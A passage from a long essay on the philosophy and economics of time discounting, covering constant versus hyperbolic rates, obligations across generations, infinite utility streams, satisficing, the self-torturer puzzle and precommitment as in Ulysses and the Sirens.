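People may differ about such cases more than Parfit supposed. In *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, Miller, Norton and Latham draw on recent experiments to argue that pure time preferences, so far as the notion makes sense, vary more from person to person than researchers had thought. The hospital case also has little direct bearing on an optimiser, because an optimiser chooses only among futures and can treat the past as the same in all of them. But the case makes it harder to claim that anyone who thinks clearly will see that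 timing never matters.

The preference for having pains behind us also makes patience hard to observe. At his tenth birthday party, Parfit resolved always to eat the marzipan last. Someone who saves the best until last and gets the dentist over with may simply like having pleasures ahead of him and pains behind him, even if he seems to give the distant future its full weight.

### How a constant rate became the standard

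Early economists mostly regarded discounting for time alone as a weakness of character or understanding. In 1937 Paul Samuelson proposed a formula that could represent such discounting, using the same constant discount factor that computer scientists now use in Markov decision processes. He chose the formula for simplicity and called several of its assumptions arbitrary. He wrote that the idea of using it to guide ethical judgments about policy deserved "the impatience of modern economists".

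Callender describes how it came to guide them anyway. In 1955 Robert Strotz asked when a person who keeps reconsidering her plans will still carry them out. He showed that she can be sure of doing so only if she discounts at a constant rate. The alternative that psychologists discuss most is hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate is high for short delays and falls for longer ones. A simple version divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in years. Suppose someone who discounts in this way can have either 10 units of some good or, a year after that, 15:

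| When she compares them | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Five years before the 10 is due | 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 | 15 ÷ 7 = 2.14 |
| One year before | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | 15 ÷ 3 = 5 |
| When the 10 is due | 10 | 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 |

Five years ahead, a person plans to pass up a reward of 10 for a reward of 15 a year later, but when the time comes she takes the 10, though only the date has changed. A constant yearly discount factor never produces such a reversal, because moving both rewards a year closer multiplies their values by the same number. With a factor of 0.5, the 10 is worth more than the 15 both on the day it is available (10 against 7.5) and five years earlier (0.31 against 0.23). With a factor of 0.9, the 15 is worth more throughout.

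Ahmed shows how someone whose preferences reverse can end up worse off by her own standards. In Ahmed's example, when Wednesday and Thursday are both some way off, Alice values a unit of well-being on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. When Wednesday is only a day away, she values the Thursday unit at 0.2 of a Wednesday unit.

1. On Monday she can expect 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday.
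2. Someone offers her 30 more units on Thursday in exchange for 20 on Wednesday. She values the 30 at 24, so she accepts, and now expects 40 and 90.
3. On Tuesday he offers her 10 more units on Wednesday in exchange for 40 on Thursday. She now values the 40 at only 8, so she accepts again.

She ends up with 50 units on each day, when she could have had 60 on each by refusing both offers.

In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived a constant discount rate from axioms, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived a rule for choosing among gambles. Economists came to treat Samuelson's convenient formula as a requirement of rationality, both because of this proof and because people who discounted differently could be exploited. A textbook published in 2016 calls a later set of such axioms the axioms of rationality for time discounting.

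A constant discount rate is a weak standard of wisdom, however. A man who halves the value of everything for each week of delay can spend his savings in a month without departing from his plan. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, compares two people who never exercise in the morning. The hyperbolic discounter sets an alarm and ignores it, while the constant discounter never sets one. The constant discounter has more consistent preferences, but few people would call him wiser.

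### Whether reason requires a constant rate

Callender argues that the standard lacks support even as a rule of consistency. He separates three conditions that discussions of reversals often run together:

- Stationarity: if a person judges two rewards at one time, delaying both by the same amount does not change which she prefers.
- Consistency: her preference between two rewards on fixed dates does not change as the dates approach.
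- Invariance: her preferences depend on how far away the rewards are, whatever today's date is.

Any two of these imply the third. The axioms for a constant discount rate rely on Stationarity, but a reversal violates Consistency. Many people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, and also prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. These preferences violate Stationarity, but the people who hold them have not changed their minds. They will do so only if they choose the $100 when the year is up, and most experimenters don't ask them again then.

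Callender cites an experiment in rural Nigeria that did go back to its participants. More of them violated Invariance than violated either Consistency or Stationarity. Of the participants, 43.4 per cent violated Consistency, but only about half of those had also violated Stationarity. The other half tended to be short of money after an unexpected fall in income, which is a sensible reason to want cash sooner.

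Stationarity also has little appeal in its own right. Suppose a woman prefers fish, vegetables, fish on three successive evenings to vegetables, fish, vegetables. Stationarity implies that she should still prefer the first menu if both begin a day later and she has fish on the first evening. But if she dislikes having fish two nights running, she could rationally switch to the second.

Callender therefore builds the best case he can for Stationarity from the other two conditions, then criticises each. The argument for Consistency is that others can exploit people who violate it. He replies that Alice loses only if she meets someone who knows when her preferences will change and at what price. Her preferences might also change for good reasons, as people's values do over a life. Invariance seems reasonable because no date is special in itself. Callender accepts this only in an empty sense,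 because in real life the passage of time brings ageing, risk and the approach of death. A person without these would be so unlike us that her preferences could not guide ours. He suggests treating time more like space. People dislike living far from a trailhead because of the roads and the traffic, and nobody looks for one constant rate at which everything should lose value per mile.

Greene agrees that, if it can be rational to discount the future, it is hard to see why each person must always keep to one rate. But he thinks the right rate is zero, except perhaps in an endless life. He says this does not depend on anyone having preferences that are purely about time. Suppose someone chooses a fish and chip shop partly because it is cheap and partly because it is more likely to give him food poisoning. The low price is a good reason to choose the shop, but it does not make the risk of food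 poisoning a good reason too. Similarly, someone may take one cookie today over two tomorrow partly because tomorrow's may be stale and partly because today is sooner. Greene says that she has still let timing, which is arbitrary, influence her choice, and that she has accepted a life she herself expects to be worse.

He also objects to citing Sidgwick or Rawls in support of a constant discount rate. Both opposed all discounting for time alone, so their views don't support a steady 5 per cent.

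Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, nevertheless derives Stationarity from neutrality. An earlier version, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, divides neutrality into two claims. One is that it should not matter whether an event is past, present or future, which gives Consistency. The other is that its calendar date should not matter, which gives Invariance. Together they require a constant discount rate but leave its size open. To get a rate of zero, a neutralist must also claim that it does not matter how long a person has to wait. On that view, someone who prefers a red car to a blue one should still prefer the red car if it arrives years later, provided she can use and enjoy it as much. Callender thinks anyone who defends this claim must be willing to call a single preference mistaken, whereas economists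 criticise only incoherent sets of preferences.

Greene reaches the same conclusion about where the disagreement lies. He suspects that economists dislike discounting as much as Sidgwick did, but have criticised inconsistency because their method allows no other objection. Someone modelling practical wisdom cannot accept that restriction, since practical wisdom includes a true view of what is worth having. The modeller may therefore ask whether Proximus is simply wrong. This does not prove that he is, but settling on a constant discount rate no longer seems the natural choice.

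In her reply to Callender, which he discusses with approval in the earlier version of his 2023 paper, Katie Steele keeps the discount rate constant by including calendar dates in the description of the outcome. Strotz had used the example of a man who wants champagne on his birthday. Steele treats birthday champagne as a different and better good than champagne the day after, so the man's preference has nothing to do with discounting. Discounting then covers only the effect of nearness to the present, and a preference that reverses for that reason alone is much harder to defend. This handles birthdays well, but it relies on redescribing outcomes, as the repair of Maurice's circular preferences did, so the modeller again needs to know which differences it makes sense to care about.

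### Weaker ties to a later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit offered a reason for discounting one's own future that does not depend on dates. He argued that people have special reason to care about their future selves because of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits. A woman of 40 has fewer of these connections to herself at 64 than to herself at 41, so she may reasonably care less about how her life goes at 64. The daughter in the example would stay with her father if her concern for her future self faded by even 1 per cent a year.

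Ahmed objects that this kind of discounting leads to losing trades like Alice's. He compares a person's mental connections to a lump that is half polonium, which decays quickly, and half uranium, which decays slowly. The lump loses atoms quickly at first, then more slowly once nearly everything left is uranium. Similarly, memories of ordinary days fade quickly, while character changes slowly. Suppose half of a person's connections are memories, half of which disappear each year, and the rest are traits, a fifth of which disappear each year. These rates are Ahmed's, with years in place of days, and are much too fast to be realistic. After one year 65 per cent of the connections remain, after two years 44.5 per cent, and after three years about 32 per cent. So 68 per cent of the connections left after the first year survive the second, and 72 per cent of those left after the second survive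 the third.

So her discount rate falls with distance, which violates Stationarity. If she discounts in the same way whatever the date, she also violates Consistency, and a trader can exploit her. She could avoid this by growing more patient at exactly the right speed as she ages, but Ahmed doubts that reason could require it, and nothing in Parfit's account would explain it. Ahmed's argument depends on the link between exploitation and irrationality, which Callender has given reasons to doubt.

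Brink's objections do not depend on that link. An addict who gives up his addiction may change a great deal, and on Parfit's view this would seem to give him less reason to reform, even though self-improvement is one of the clearest requirements of prudence. Brink also argues that near and distant years are equally parts of a person's life, regardless of how similar they are. Parfit had already replied that cousins and children are equally relatives, yet a cousin has a weaker claim on a man's estate. Brink answers that the estate belongs to the man alone, and that a fairer comparison would be property owned by the whole family. If the daughter's life belongs to her at 64 as much as at 40, she cannot give her older self a weaker claim on it, as the man can with a cousin.

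### Obligations to people near in time

A person might give equal weight to every time in her own life and still owe more to people who live closer to her in time. The usual objection is that a person's date of birth does not affect how deserving or needy she is. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, replies that people can justifiably care more about some people than others without thinking that the others matter less. For example, he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but does not think that she has a higher moral status or that everyone should put her first.

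Mogensen applies this to generations. People may favour their children, and less strongly their grandchildren, over strangers. Since kinship usually weakens with each generation, a discount rate could roughly measure it. But a person alive today will not be an ancestor of most people alive in the next century, and has no closer tie to an unrelated child born in 2050 than to one born in 2150. Mogensen suggests that this matters less for decisions humanity makes as a whole, such as climate policy, because the next generation are the children of humanity as a whole.

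On this view, time matters only as a proxy for kinship. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the bolder claim that nearness in time itself strengthens some duties. He imagines a woman trapped in a bunker who can deactivate only one of two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. Many people to whom Lloyd has described the case think she should save the 5,000.

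Surveys partly support him. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64 per cent of respondents said that a death from pollution a hundred years from now was as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save a hundred years from now to be as good as one that saved 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. Some respondents may have doubted that the later programme would work, in which case they were discounting for risk.

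Lloyd explains the duty by what people can still influence. The woman in the bunker and the people of the first town face almost the same future, so they share the burden of deciding what to do about it. By the time the second missile fires, seventy years of that future will be over. He suggests that this shared burden creates a special obligation, as friendship does. He accepts that the explanation covers only those who can have moral duties themselves. Awkwardly, this means it would give the woman no extra reason to save the first town's babies.

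The weight given to people's lives also cannot keep shrinking at a constant rate as they become more distant in time. At 1.5 per cent a year, one life today would outweigh a billion lives 1,400 years from now, and Lloyd thinks no distance in time could justify that. He therefore wants the weight to level off above zero, because people owe something to everyone, however remote. On his view, the right choice can then change as the events get closer. Suppose the duty to save falls to half strength within seventy years and stays there. Five days before the first missile fires, the 5,000 count in full and the 6,000 count as 3,000, so the woman should save the first town. A century earlier, the people in both towns would have counted for half, so anyone choosing then should have saved the second. Lloyd accepts this reversal too, so his wise person could not also be an optimiser with a constant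 discount rate.

### Harms a century away

Climate policy shows how much depends on the rate, because the costs of cutting emissions come early and many of the benefits come late. Economists often begin with a formula that Ramsey gave in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which to discount future consumption, δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much good from an extra pound.

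Mogensen describes the dispute that followed Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change. Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed sharply about how much to cut emissions in the near future, mainly because they discounted the future differently. Part of the difference was δ, which Stern set at 0.1 per cent and Nordhaus at 1.5 per cent. After a century, a harm keeps 90 per cent of its weight at Stern's rate (1 ÷ 1.001¹⁰⁰) and 23 per cent at Nordhaus's (1 ÷ 1.015¹⁰⁰).

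Growth would reduce both figures. Suppose consumption rises by 2 per cent a year and η is 1. People in a hundred years will then be about seven times as rich as people today, and an extra pound will do them about 14 per cent as much good. It would be worth spending about £12.50 today to prevent £100 of damage to them with Stern's δ, and about £3.10 with Nordhaus's. This fourfold difference comes entirely from pure time preference.

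Stern regarded any pure time preference as indefensible and set δ at 0.1 per cent, rather than zero, only to allow for the risk that humanity will die out. At this rate, that risk comes to nearly 10 per cent over a century. An economist who thought the risk ten times smaller could therefore use a lower figure without changing her ethics. Nordhaus complained that Stern's impartiality between generations came from the British utilitarian tradition, but Mogensen points out that Rawls and many other critics of utilitarianism also think a harm is equally bad whether it happens now or in a century.

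### Patience and wisdom

Patience is not the same as wisdom. A neutral person gives every year the same weight, but some patient people give later years too much. Callender mentions South Korea's long working hours as a possible case of people postponing happiness for too long. Other people have good reason to be impatient. Where many people die young and food and safe lodging are uncertain, taking what is available now may be the best long-term policy. Even Irving Fisher, an economist who mostly shared his colleagues' low opinion of impatience, admitted that poverty could make it partly rational.

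The daughter's choice also shows that impatience can lead to a good decision for a bad reason. Suppose it would be wise to stay, and she stays because she discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. Staying then scores 226 and going 222, but only because the eight years in which her father needs her come first. If he were healthy now and would need her for the last eight of the twenty-five years, the same rate would reduce the value of staying to 212, and she would go. Without discounting, the totals would be 250 for going and 246 for staying in both cases. Few people would think that her father had a weaker claim on her because he was going to need her later.

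## Deciding where the horizon lies

The daughter also has to decide how many years to count. Without discounting, eight years of care add 96 to the value of staying, while the post abroad adds 4 a year to the value of going. Staying therefore scores higher on any horizon shorter than 24 years. The plans tie at 24 years, and going scores higher at 25, when she is 65 and retires. If she meant to retire at 62, the horizon would be 22 years and staying would score higher.

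A longer horizon can reverse the result again. Suppose she will live to 85 and that, if she goes, regret about her father will take half a point off each of her twenty years of retirement. Then going scores 240 and staying scores 246. So she should stay if she counts twenty years, go if she counts twenty-five, and stay if she counts forty-five. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but it provides no reason to prefer one horizon to another.

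Retirement is an odd horizon to choose, since she will still have a life to live. Her death makes sense as a limit if only her own good matters, but her work abroad may benefit people who outlive her. Anyone who accepts temporal neutrality should be suspicious of every cut-off, because giving each year full weight up to a certain date and none afterwards is a more abrupt kind of discounting than any steady rate. To be consistent, they seem to need an infinite horizon.

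### Totals that never stop growing

Without an end date, undiscounted totals stop being useful. If the farmer with the well grows 10 tonnes of grain a year for ever, her total is infinite. It is still infinite if a leaking pipe cuts the harvest to 9 tonnes, although she is worse off every year. According to Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, this is why Ramsey used a discount rate in some of his calculations despite condemning the practice.

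The overtaking criterion, which economists owe to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, compares running totals instead. One plan is better than another if, from some date onwards, its running total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. In symbols, plan x is better than plan y if

lim inf [(x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂) + … + (xₙ − yₙ)] > 0 as n grows without limit.

Mending the pipe puts the farmer 1 tonne ahead after one year and 50 ahead after fifty, so she should mend it. The lead must exceed a fixed amount because a looser rule that accepted any lead, however small, would prefer 1 unit now to half a unit now, a quarter next year, an eighth the year after and so on for ever. Both plans add up to 1, so the looser rule contains a hidden impatience, as Lauwers (2009) points out in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*.

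Under this criterion, a small benefit that lasts for ever can outweigh a large temporary one. Suppose the daughter founded something abroad that did 0.01 units of good every year for ever, and going had no other advantage. It would take 9,600 years to overtake the good of caring for her father for eight years, but going would still rank higher. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected to undiscounted totals on similar grounds. If the first generation can make an investment that yields returns for ever, the best plan requires that generation to give up almost everything.

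But discounting can go wrong in the opposite direction, as a forest example from Lauwers shows. People can cut the forest at a rate that lets it survive, which gives every generation 0.25. Or several generations can hold back and receive 0.1 each, after which the same number cut all they want and receive 1 each. The forest then dies, and later generations receive nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99 per generation, the best plan of the second kind has 79 generations holding back and 79 cutting all they want. It scores about 30, while keeping the forest scores 25. A factor closer to 1 only postpones the felling. Keeping the forest wins under the overtaking criterion, because its running total passes the other plan's in the 348th generation and stays ahead.

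The criterion also cannot rank some plans. Suppose one plan yields 5 tonnes in the first year, nothing in even years and 10 in later odd years, while another yields 10 in even years and nothing in odd ones. The first plan's total is 5 tonnes ahead after every odd year and 5 behind after every even year. Neither plan stays ahead for good, so the criterion does not rank them.

### The price of treating all periods alike

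Economists have asked whether some better rule could rank every pair of endless plans. They usually want it to meet three conditions, besides transitivity:

- Equal treatment: exchanging what happens in any two periods leaves a plan exactly as good as before.
- Sensitivity, or the Pareto principle: a plan that is better in at least one period and worse in none is better overall.
- Completeness: of any two plans, one is better or they are equally good.

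In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no ranking meets all three conditions if it must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change to every period cannot greatly change a plan's place in the ranking. Someone might reply that continuity is a mathematical convenience and give it up. But Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, showed that even without continuity, no rule that gives every plan a numerical score can combine equal treatment with sensitivity. One way to prove this needs only plans in which every year is worth 0 or 1:

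1. Put all the fractions between 0 and 1 in an endless list and assign one to each year. For any number r between 0 and 1, let plan r be worth 1 in the years whose fractions are below r, and 0 in the rest.
2. Improve plan r by changing a single 0 to 1. Sensitivity requires a higher score, so there is a gap on the number line between the old score and the new one.
3. If s is larger than r, plan s has all the good years of plan r and endlessly many more. Even the improved plan r must score lower than plan s. (If its extra good year is one that plan s lacks, equal treatment allows us to exchange it for one that plan s has.)
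4. The gaps for different numbers therefore never overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as there are numbers between 0 and 1. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are not.

This matters for the optimisation model because an optimiser works with scores. But a ranking need not come from scores, and in 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete rankings with both properties exist. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume a choice of one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for choosing.

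In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) showed that this reliance is unavoidable. He weakened sensitivity so that it applies only when a plan is better in every period. Even then, the axioms behind almost all of formal economics are not enough to prove that such a ranking exists, and nobody can describe one explicitly. In a correction to the paper, Greinecker and Nielsen confirmed that these main results stand, although one of the preliminary theorems was wrong. Lauwers proved a similar theorem for plans made up only of 0s and 1s, assuming sensitivity only to improvements in infinitely many periods. The mathematician Hermann Weyl had compared proofs like Svensson's to announcing that a treasure exists without giving its location, and Lauwers adds that nobody will ever find this one.

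These theorems count against the idea that a wise person could in principle score every possible endless future while treating all times alike. They do not apply to plans with a last year, and they do not stop the farmer from deciding to mend her pipe. But a wise person who wants to rank endless futures has to give something up. Koopmans, whose axioms lead to a constant discount rate, gave up equal treatment although he thought it ethically preferable. He called the resulting loss to distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Lauwers argues that giving up completeness should be an option too. The overtaking criterion does give it up, so anyone who uses it must accept that some choices have no answer. Turning the criterion into a score would not fill these gaps, because *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves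 that no scores agree with all its rankings.

### When the next option is always better

A ranking that compares every pair of options may still have no best option. Suppose the trustees of a charity hold a fund that could do 100 units of good today, and that the fund and the good it can do both grow by 2 per cent a year. If there is no deadline for spending it, waiting another year always does more good, so no spending date is best.

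- With no end date and no discounting, spending next year is always better than spending this year, so no date is best.
- If they must spend it within 100 years, the best date is the last one, when it will do 724 units of good.
- If they discount at 3 per cent a year, the best date is today, since waiting a year turns 100 units into 99.

A moving horizon would be worse than any of these. If the trustees looked 100 years ahead but started the count again each January, the best date to spend the money would always be a century away, so they would never spend anything.

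Cliff Landesman raised this problem about a charitable trust, and John Pollock about an immortal drinker whose bottle of wine improves for ever. The overtaking criterion does rank the drinker's options, with each later date better than the one before and never drinking worst of all. But if she follows the ranking one step at a time, she always waits and so never drinks the wine, which is the worst option.

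The obvious reply is that she should open the bottle once the wine is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing". It is common, but Tenenbaum's *Acting and satisficing* explains why ordinary examples are compatible with maximising. Someone selling a house can reasonably accept $150,000 even if she expects that waiting would bring more. But if a buyer offers her a choice between $150,000 and $160,000, it would be absurd to take the lower sum because it is good enough. The maximiser can explain the difference. Waiting for a better offer takes time and causes worry, while accepting the higher sum already on offer does not, so a seller who takes $150,000 rather than wait still gets the most of what she cares about overall.

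That explanation does not apply to the immortal drinker, since she loses nothing by waiting. She settles for less than she could have because, whenever she drinks, waiting longer would have been better, and never drinking would be worst of all. Her satisficing is therefore not a shortcut for someone too busy to find the best option.

She still needs to know how good is good enough. In *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, Andreou (2023) argues that when no option is best, a person should choose one from the highest category available, such as "great" rather than merely "good". This works for the wine, which at some point becomes superb and stays in that category as it improves. It helps the trustees less, because their fund might one day save a town, later a country and later still several countries, and these outcomes are hard to place in one category. Andreou limits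 her proposal to cases with finitely many categories, and the fund may not be such a case.

### The self-torturer

Setting an end date may not avoid the problem. The wine and the fund depend on an endless future, but Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer shows that a finite list of options can also have no best member. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) describes a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down.

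1. He cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to move up and take the money.
2. He can feel the difference between settings that are far apart. At 1,000 he would be in constant pain for the rest of his life, and would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0.
3. His preferences therefore run in a circle. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000.
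4. Whatever setting he stops at, he prefers another one, so none of the 1,001 is best.

A defender of the optimisation model can reply that if the whole journey costs the man more than $10 million in pain, and the costs of the steps add up to the cost of the journey, then at least one step costs more than $10,000. On this argument, he should refuse that step even though he cannot feel it.

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, replies with a case in which the offer is made only once. Suppose someone's bad back already hurts exactly as much as one of the settings on the dial. A company offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will raise the pain to the next setting, and she cannot tell the two apart. Accepting seems quite reasonable, whichever setting her back matches. The defender has to say that accepting would be irrational for at least one setting, provided the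 money is worth less to her than the supposed cost of that step. The dispute is over whether a difference in pain that nobody can feel makes a life worse. If it does, the man has made a mistake about a cost he cannot detect; otherwise, the costs do not add up in the way the arithmetic requires.

### Ends without sharp edges

Tenenbaum thinks most of life has the same structure. Nearly all human ends are extended, because people achieve them by doing many things over time. They are also indeterminate, because nobody has fixed in advance exactly what would count as success. In his example, someone baking a cake stops to listen to the radio. One more millisecond of radio never makes the difference between an acceptable cake and a failure, but a baker who prefers listening and always acts on that preference will never finish the cake.

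Tenenbaum concludes that maximising at each moment cannot be the right way to pursue such ends. He proposes instead that a person may pass up what she would most like to do at the moment to pursue a longer aim, and that she must do so often enough over the whole period. The baker may go back to the eggs now or a little later, but he will have acted irrationally if he never goes back, even if there was no particular moment at which he had to.

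The same reasoning supports satisficing. Tenenbaum imagines a woman who wants both to sing and to run a marathon, but cannot do both at once. Neither aim determines how much singing an hour of training is worth. She can resolve the conflict by aiming at enough singing for someone who is training and enough training for someone who sings. One more second of singing would never spoil her chances in the marathon, so there is no greatest amount of singing compatible with it, and "enough" is the only standard she can meet.

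Tenenbaum uses "practical judgment" to mean the ability to do enough over a long period when no particular occasion demands it. People with less of it need policies. A novelist might resolve to write 2,000 words a week, or to lock her door every Wednesday from nine to seven. A stricter policy makes her less likely to mismanage the book, but it also rules out more of the other things she cares about.

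This ability looks like part of practical wisdom, and an optimiser that maximises moment by moment would lack it. But Tenenbaum's theory covers only the efficient and coherent pursuit of ends, and does not address whether they are worth pursuing. He also accepts a role for optimisation, and is happy to borrow from decision theory where an aim has a clear internal order, as when someone is investing money and more is simply better.

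### Whether "enough" can guide anyone

Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, doubts that Tenenbaum's principle can guide a person while she acts. Someone intends to read *War and Peace* over the summer holidays. Each day he would rather swim, and the principle permits him to, because it requires only that he read enough by September. Tenenbaum also says that a writer who spends too much of his first days on the job watching football, then finds a routine and finishes his book, was never irrational. Mayr objects that the writer could not have known during those first days that he would find a routine. If later events determine whether he was complying with the principle, he could not have been following it at the time.

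Mayr's remedy is to take account of our own unreliability. Suppose the reader knows that he always puts novels off, puts this one off too, and finishes it only because he breaks a leg and can no longer swim. He got what he wanted, but he took a foolish risk. This seems right, and it partly restores the case for optimisation. Skipping one day's reading does no harm in itself, but it may raise the chance that he never starts, and an optimiser can count that against skipping.

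Andreou accepts much of Tenenbaum's view but thinks he excuses too much. In her view, a self-torturer chooses badly if he stops at setting 0 because being poor and free of pain is satisfactory, when setting 20 would have been great. She also questions whether a person can be irrational over a whole period without being irrational at any moment in it. At three o'clock on a given afternoon, the failed novelist is "reading one more web page", but she is also "frittering away her life", and the second description already shows what is wrong.

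White objects to the permission to pass up the better option of the moment. Suppose a power plant near a philosopher's office leaks radiation and the authorities advise people to leave. He stays to work on an article, though he could write it just as well at home. He must write on some occasions to finish it, so the permission seems to let him stay, but staying is absurd. The natural repair is to require him to take an option that clearly advances one of his projects if passing up the alternative would set none of them back. But that repair would also require the self-torturer to take the money every week.

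### Optimising over whole plans

The self-torturer's mistake may be to optimise one step at a time. Comparing complete plans at the outset, each with its own stopping point, would help him see what is at stake, because he would compare setting 800 with setting 0 and not just with 799. But it would not give him a best plan. He would still prefer stopping at 301 to stopping at 300, so his preferences among plans would be circular, like his preferences among settings.

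White adopts a solution from the philosopher Erik Carlson. The man should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. If his preferences are too vague for that, he should compare settings at wider intervals, such as 0, 50 and 100, using the narrowest interval at which he can tell that he has gone too far. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting on this shorter list, but prefers some earlier setting to 350, he plans to stop at 300. The shorter list has a sensible stopping point because it omits 301, which he would still prefer to 300 in a direct comparison. Optimising over plans therefore works only after he has decided which comparisons to ignore.

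He also needs a reason to stop when he reaches 300. Michael Bratman, who studies how intentions guide action over time, suggests that if the man abandons his plan once, he should expect to slide to 1,000. Tenenbaum asks why the man should expect that, when he might stop at 301. Mayr answers that with so much pain at stake, a serious risk of sliding is reason enough to stop at 300.

White thinks that all such answers depend too much on the man having made a plan. Someone who never made one and drifted up to 1,000 would have broken no resolution, but he would plainly have gone wrong. White therefore proposes that the man should turn the dial only if doing so could have been a step in a plan he could reasonably have adopted at the start. This makes options he has already passed up relevant to what he does now, which Gustafsson's argument about the recruitment agent ruled out.

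White defends this with the example of a man who promises to buy milk on the way home. If the nearby shop happens to close early, he need not walk to a distant one. If it closes while he is having a beer with friends, he should make the walk, although the distance is the same. It would have been unreasonable to plan on going to the pub and then home without the milk, so he is not permitted to do the same thing through two separate decisions.

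The rule is a sensible form of the optimiser's whole-plan view, but it applies only where a person could have foreseen her later choices well enough to plan for them. White says he could not have decided last week how much time to spend on e-mail today. The self-torturer knows in his first week every choice he will face about the dial, whereas the daughter, at 40, has only a rough idea of what her options will be at 50.

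## Allowing for values that change

The daughter also has only a rough idea of what she will care about at 50. So far this report has used one set of scores for her whole life, but some of her values will probably change over twenty-five or forty-five years. If they do, an optimiser needs a rule for which values to maximise. The easiest cases are those in which a person foresees a change and does not want it.

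### Ulysses and the Sirens

In the *Odyssey*, Circe warns Ulysses that he will sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Suppose that beforehand he scores hearing the song and sailing on at 10, blocking his ears with wax at 8, and hearing the song and steering for the Sirens at 0. Once he hears them, he will want to steer for them more than anything else, so an optimiser who overlooked this change would listen untied and die.

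Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used lines from this episode as an epigraph. He thought someone who expects to abandon his own plans has two sensible policies. One, which he called consistent planning, is to plan around the later desire, like the drinker who stays away from the bar. Ulysses would then use the wax and score 8. The other policy is to bind himself, by removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. If the discomfort of the ropes lowers Ulysses's score by 1, he hears the song and scores 9. Strotz bound himself in a small way by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

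Both policies fit the optimisation model. The modeller scores everything by the values Ulysses has on Circe's island and treats his later desire as one more fact about the voyage. But Ulysses does better by binding himself, so having more options can be worse. This is never true for an optimiser whose values stay fixed and who chooses without error or effort. Jon Elster, a social theorist, later made the ropes a famous example of this. Strotz thought people would bind themselves more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Since they are not, they will also give something up to keep their options open.

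Some philosophers think a rational person can often keep to a plan without being bound to it, as Ulysses was by ropes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised May 2025) describes several versions of this view. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argue that being rational means following whatever way of deliberating best serves a person's concerns, even if it sometimes requires an act that does not serve them best. A resolute Ulysses would listen untied, sail on because that was his plan, and score 10. Bratman's more modest requirement is that people have reason to keep to a plan when nothing is wrong with it, and should usually not abandon it if they will regret doing so.

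Resoluteness departs further from optimisation, because the plan gives Ulysses a reason to sail on even when all his scores favour the Sirens. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises a problem for this view. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By the afternoon she will either have the money or not, so drinking will gain her nothing, and since she knows this, she can hardly form the intention. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that if she did well to adopt the plan, she should drink, which some philosophers find completely counter-intuitive. In later work, Bratman suggests that when reason requires someone to keep to a plan, she may also be under rational pressure to change her current preferences to match. She could then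 be maximising when she acts, but using scores that her plan helped to set.

All three policies side with the earlier Ulysses. In *Ulysses Unbound*, adapted from a November 2025 lecture, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Strotz offers a partial answer. He would trust people to plan their own saving and spending as long as the plan starts a couple of years later, because no temptation is near when they make it. This favours the earlier Ulysses, still on Circe's island. Another reason to trust him is that the later Ulysses's preferences will last only until the ship is out of earshot.

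Neither test works when a change lasts. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit vast estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. By the time he inherits, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man is in an important sense a different person and cannot release her from a promise she made to the younger one. But the older man's change of mind is lasting, and he would ask again the following year. A reader who sides with his younger self may do so only because they prefer the younger man's politics.

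### Choices that approve themselves

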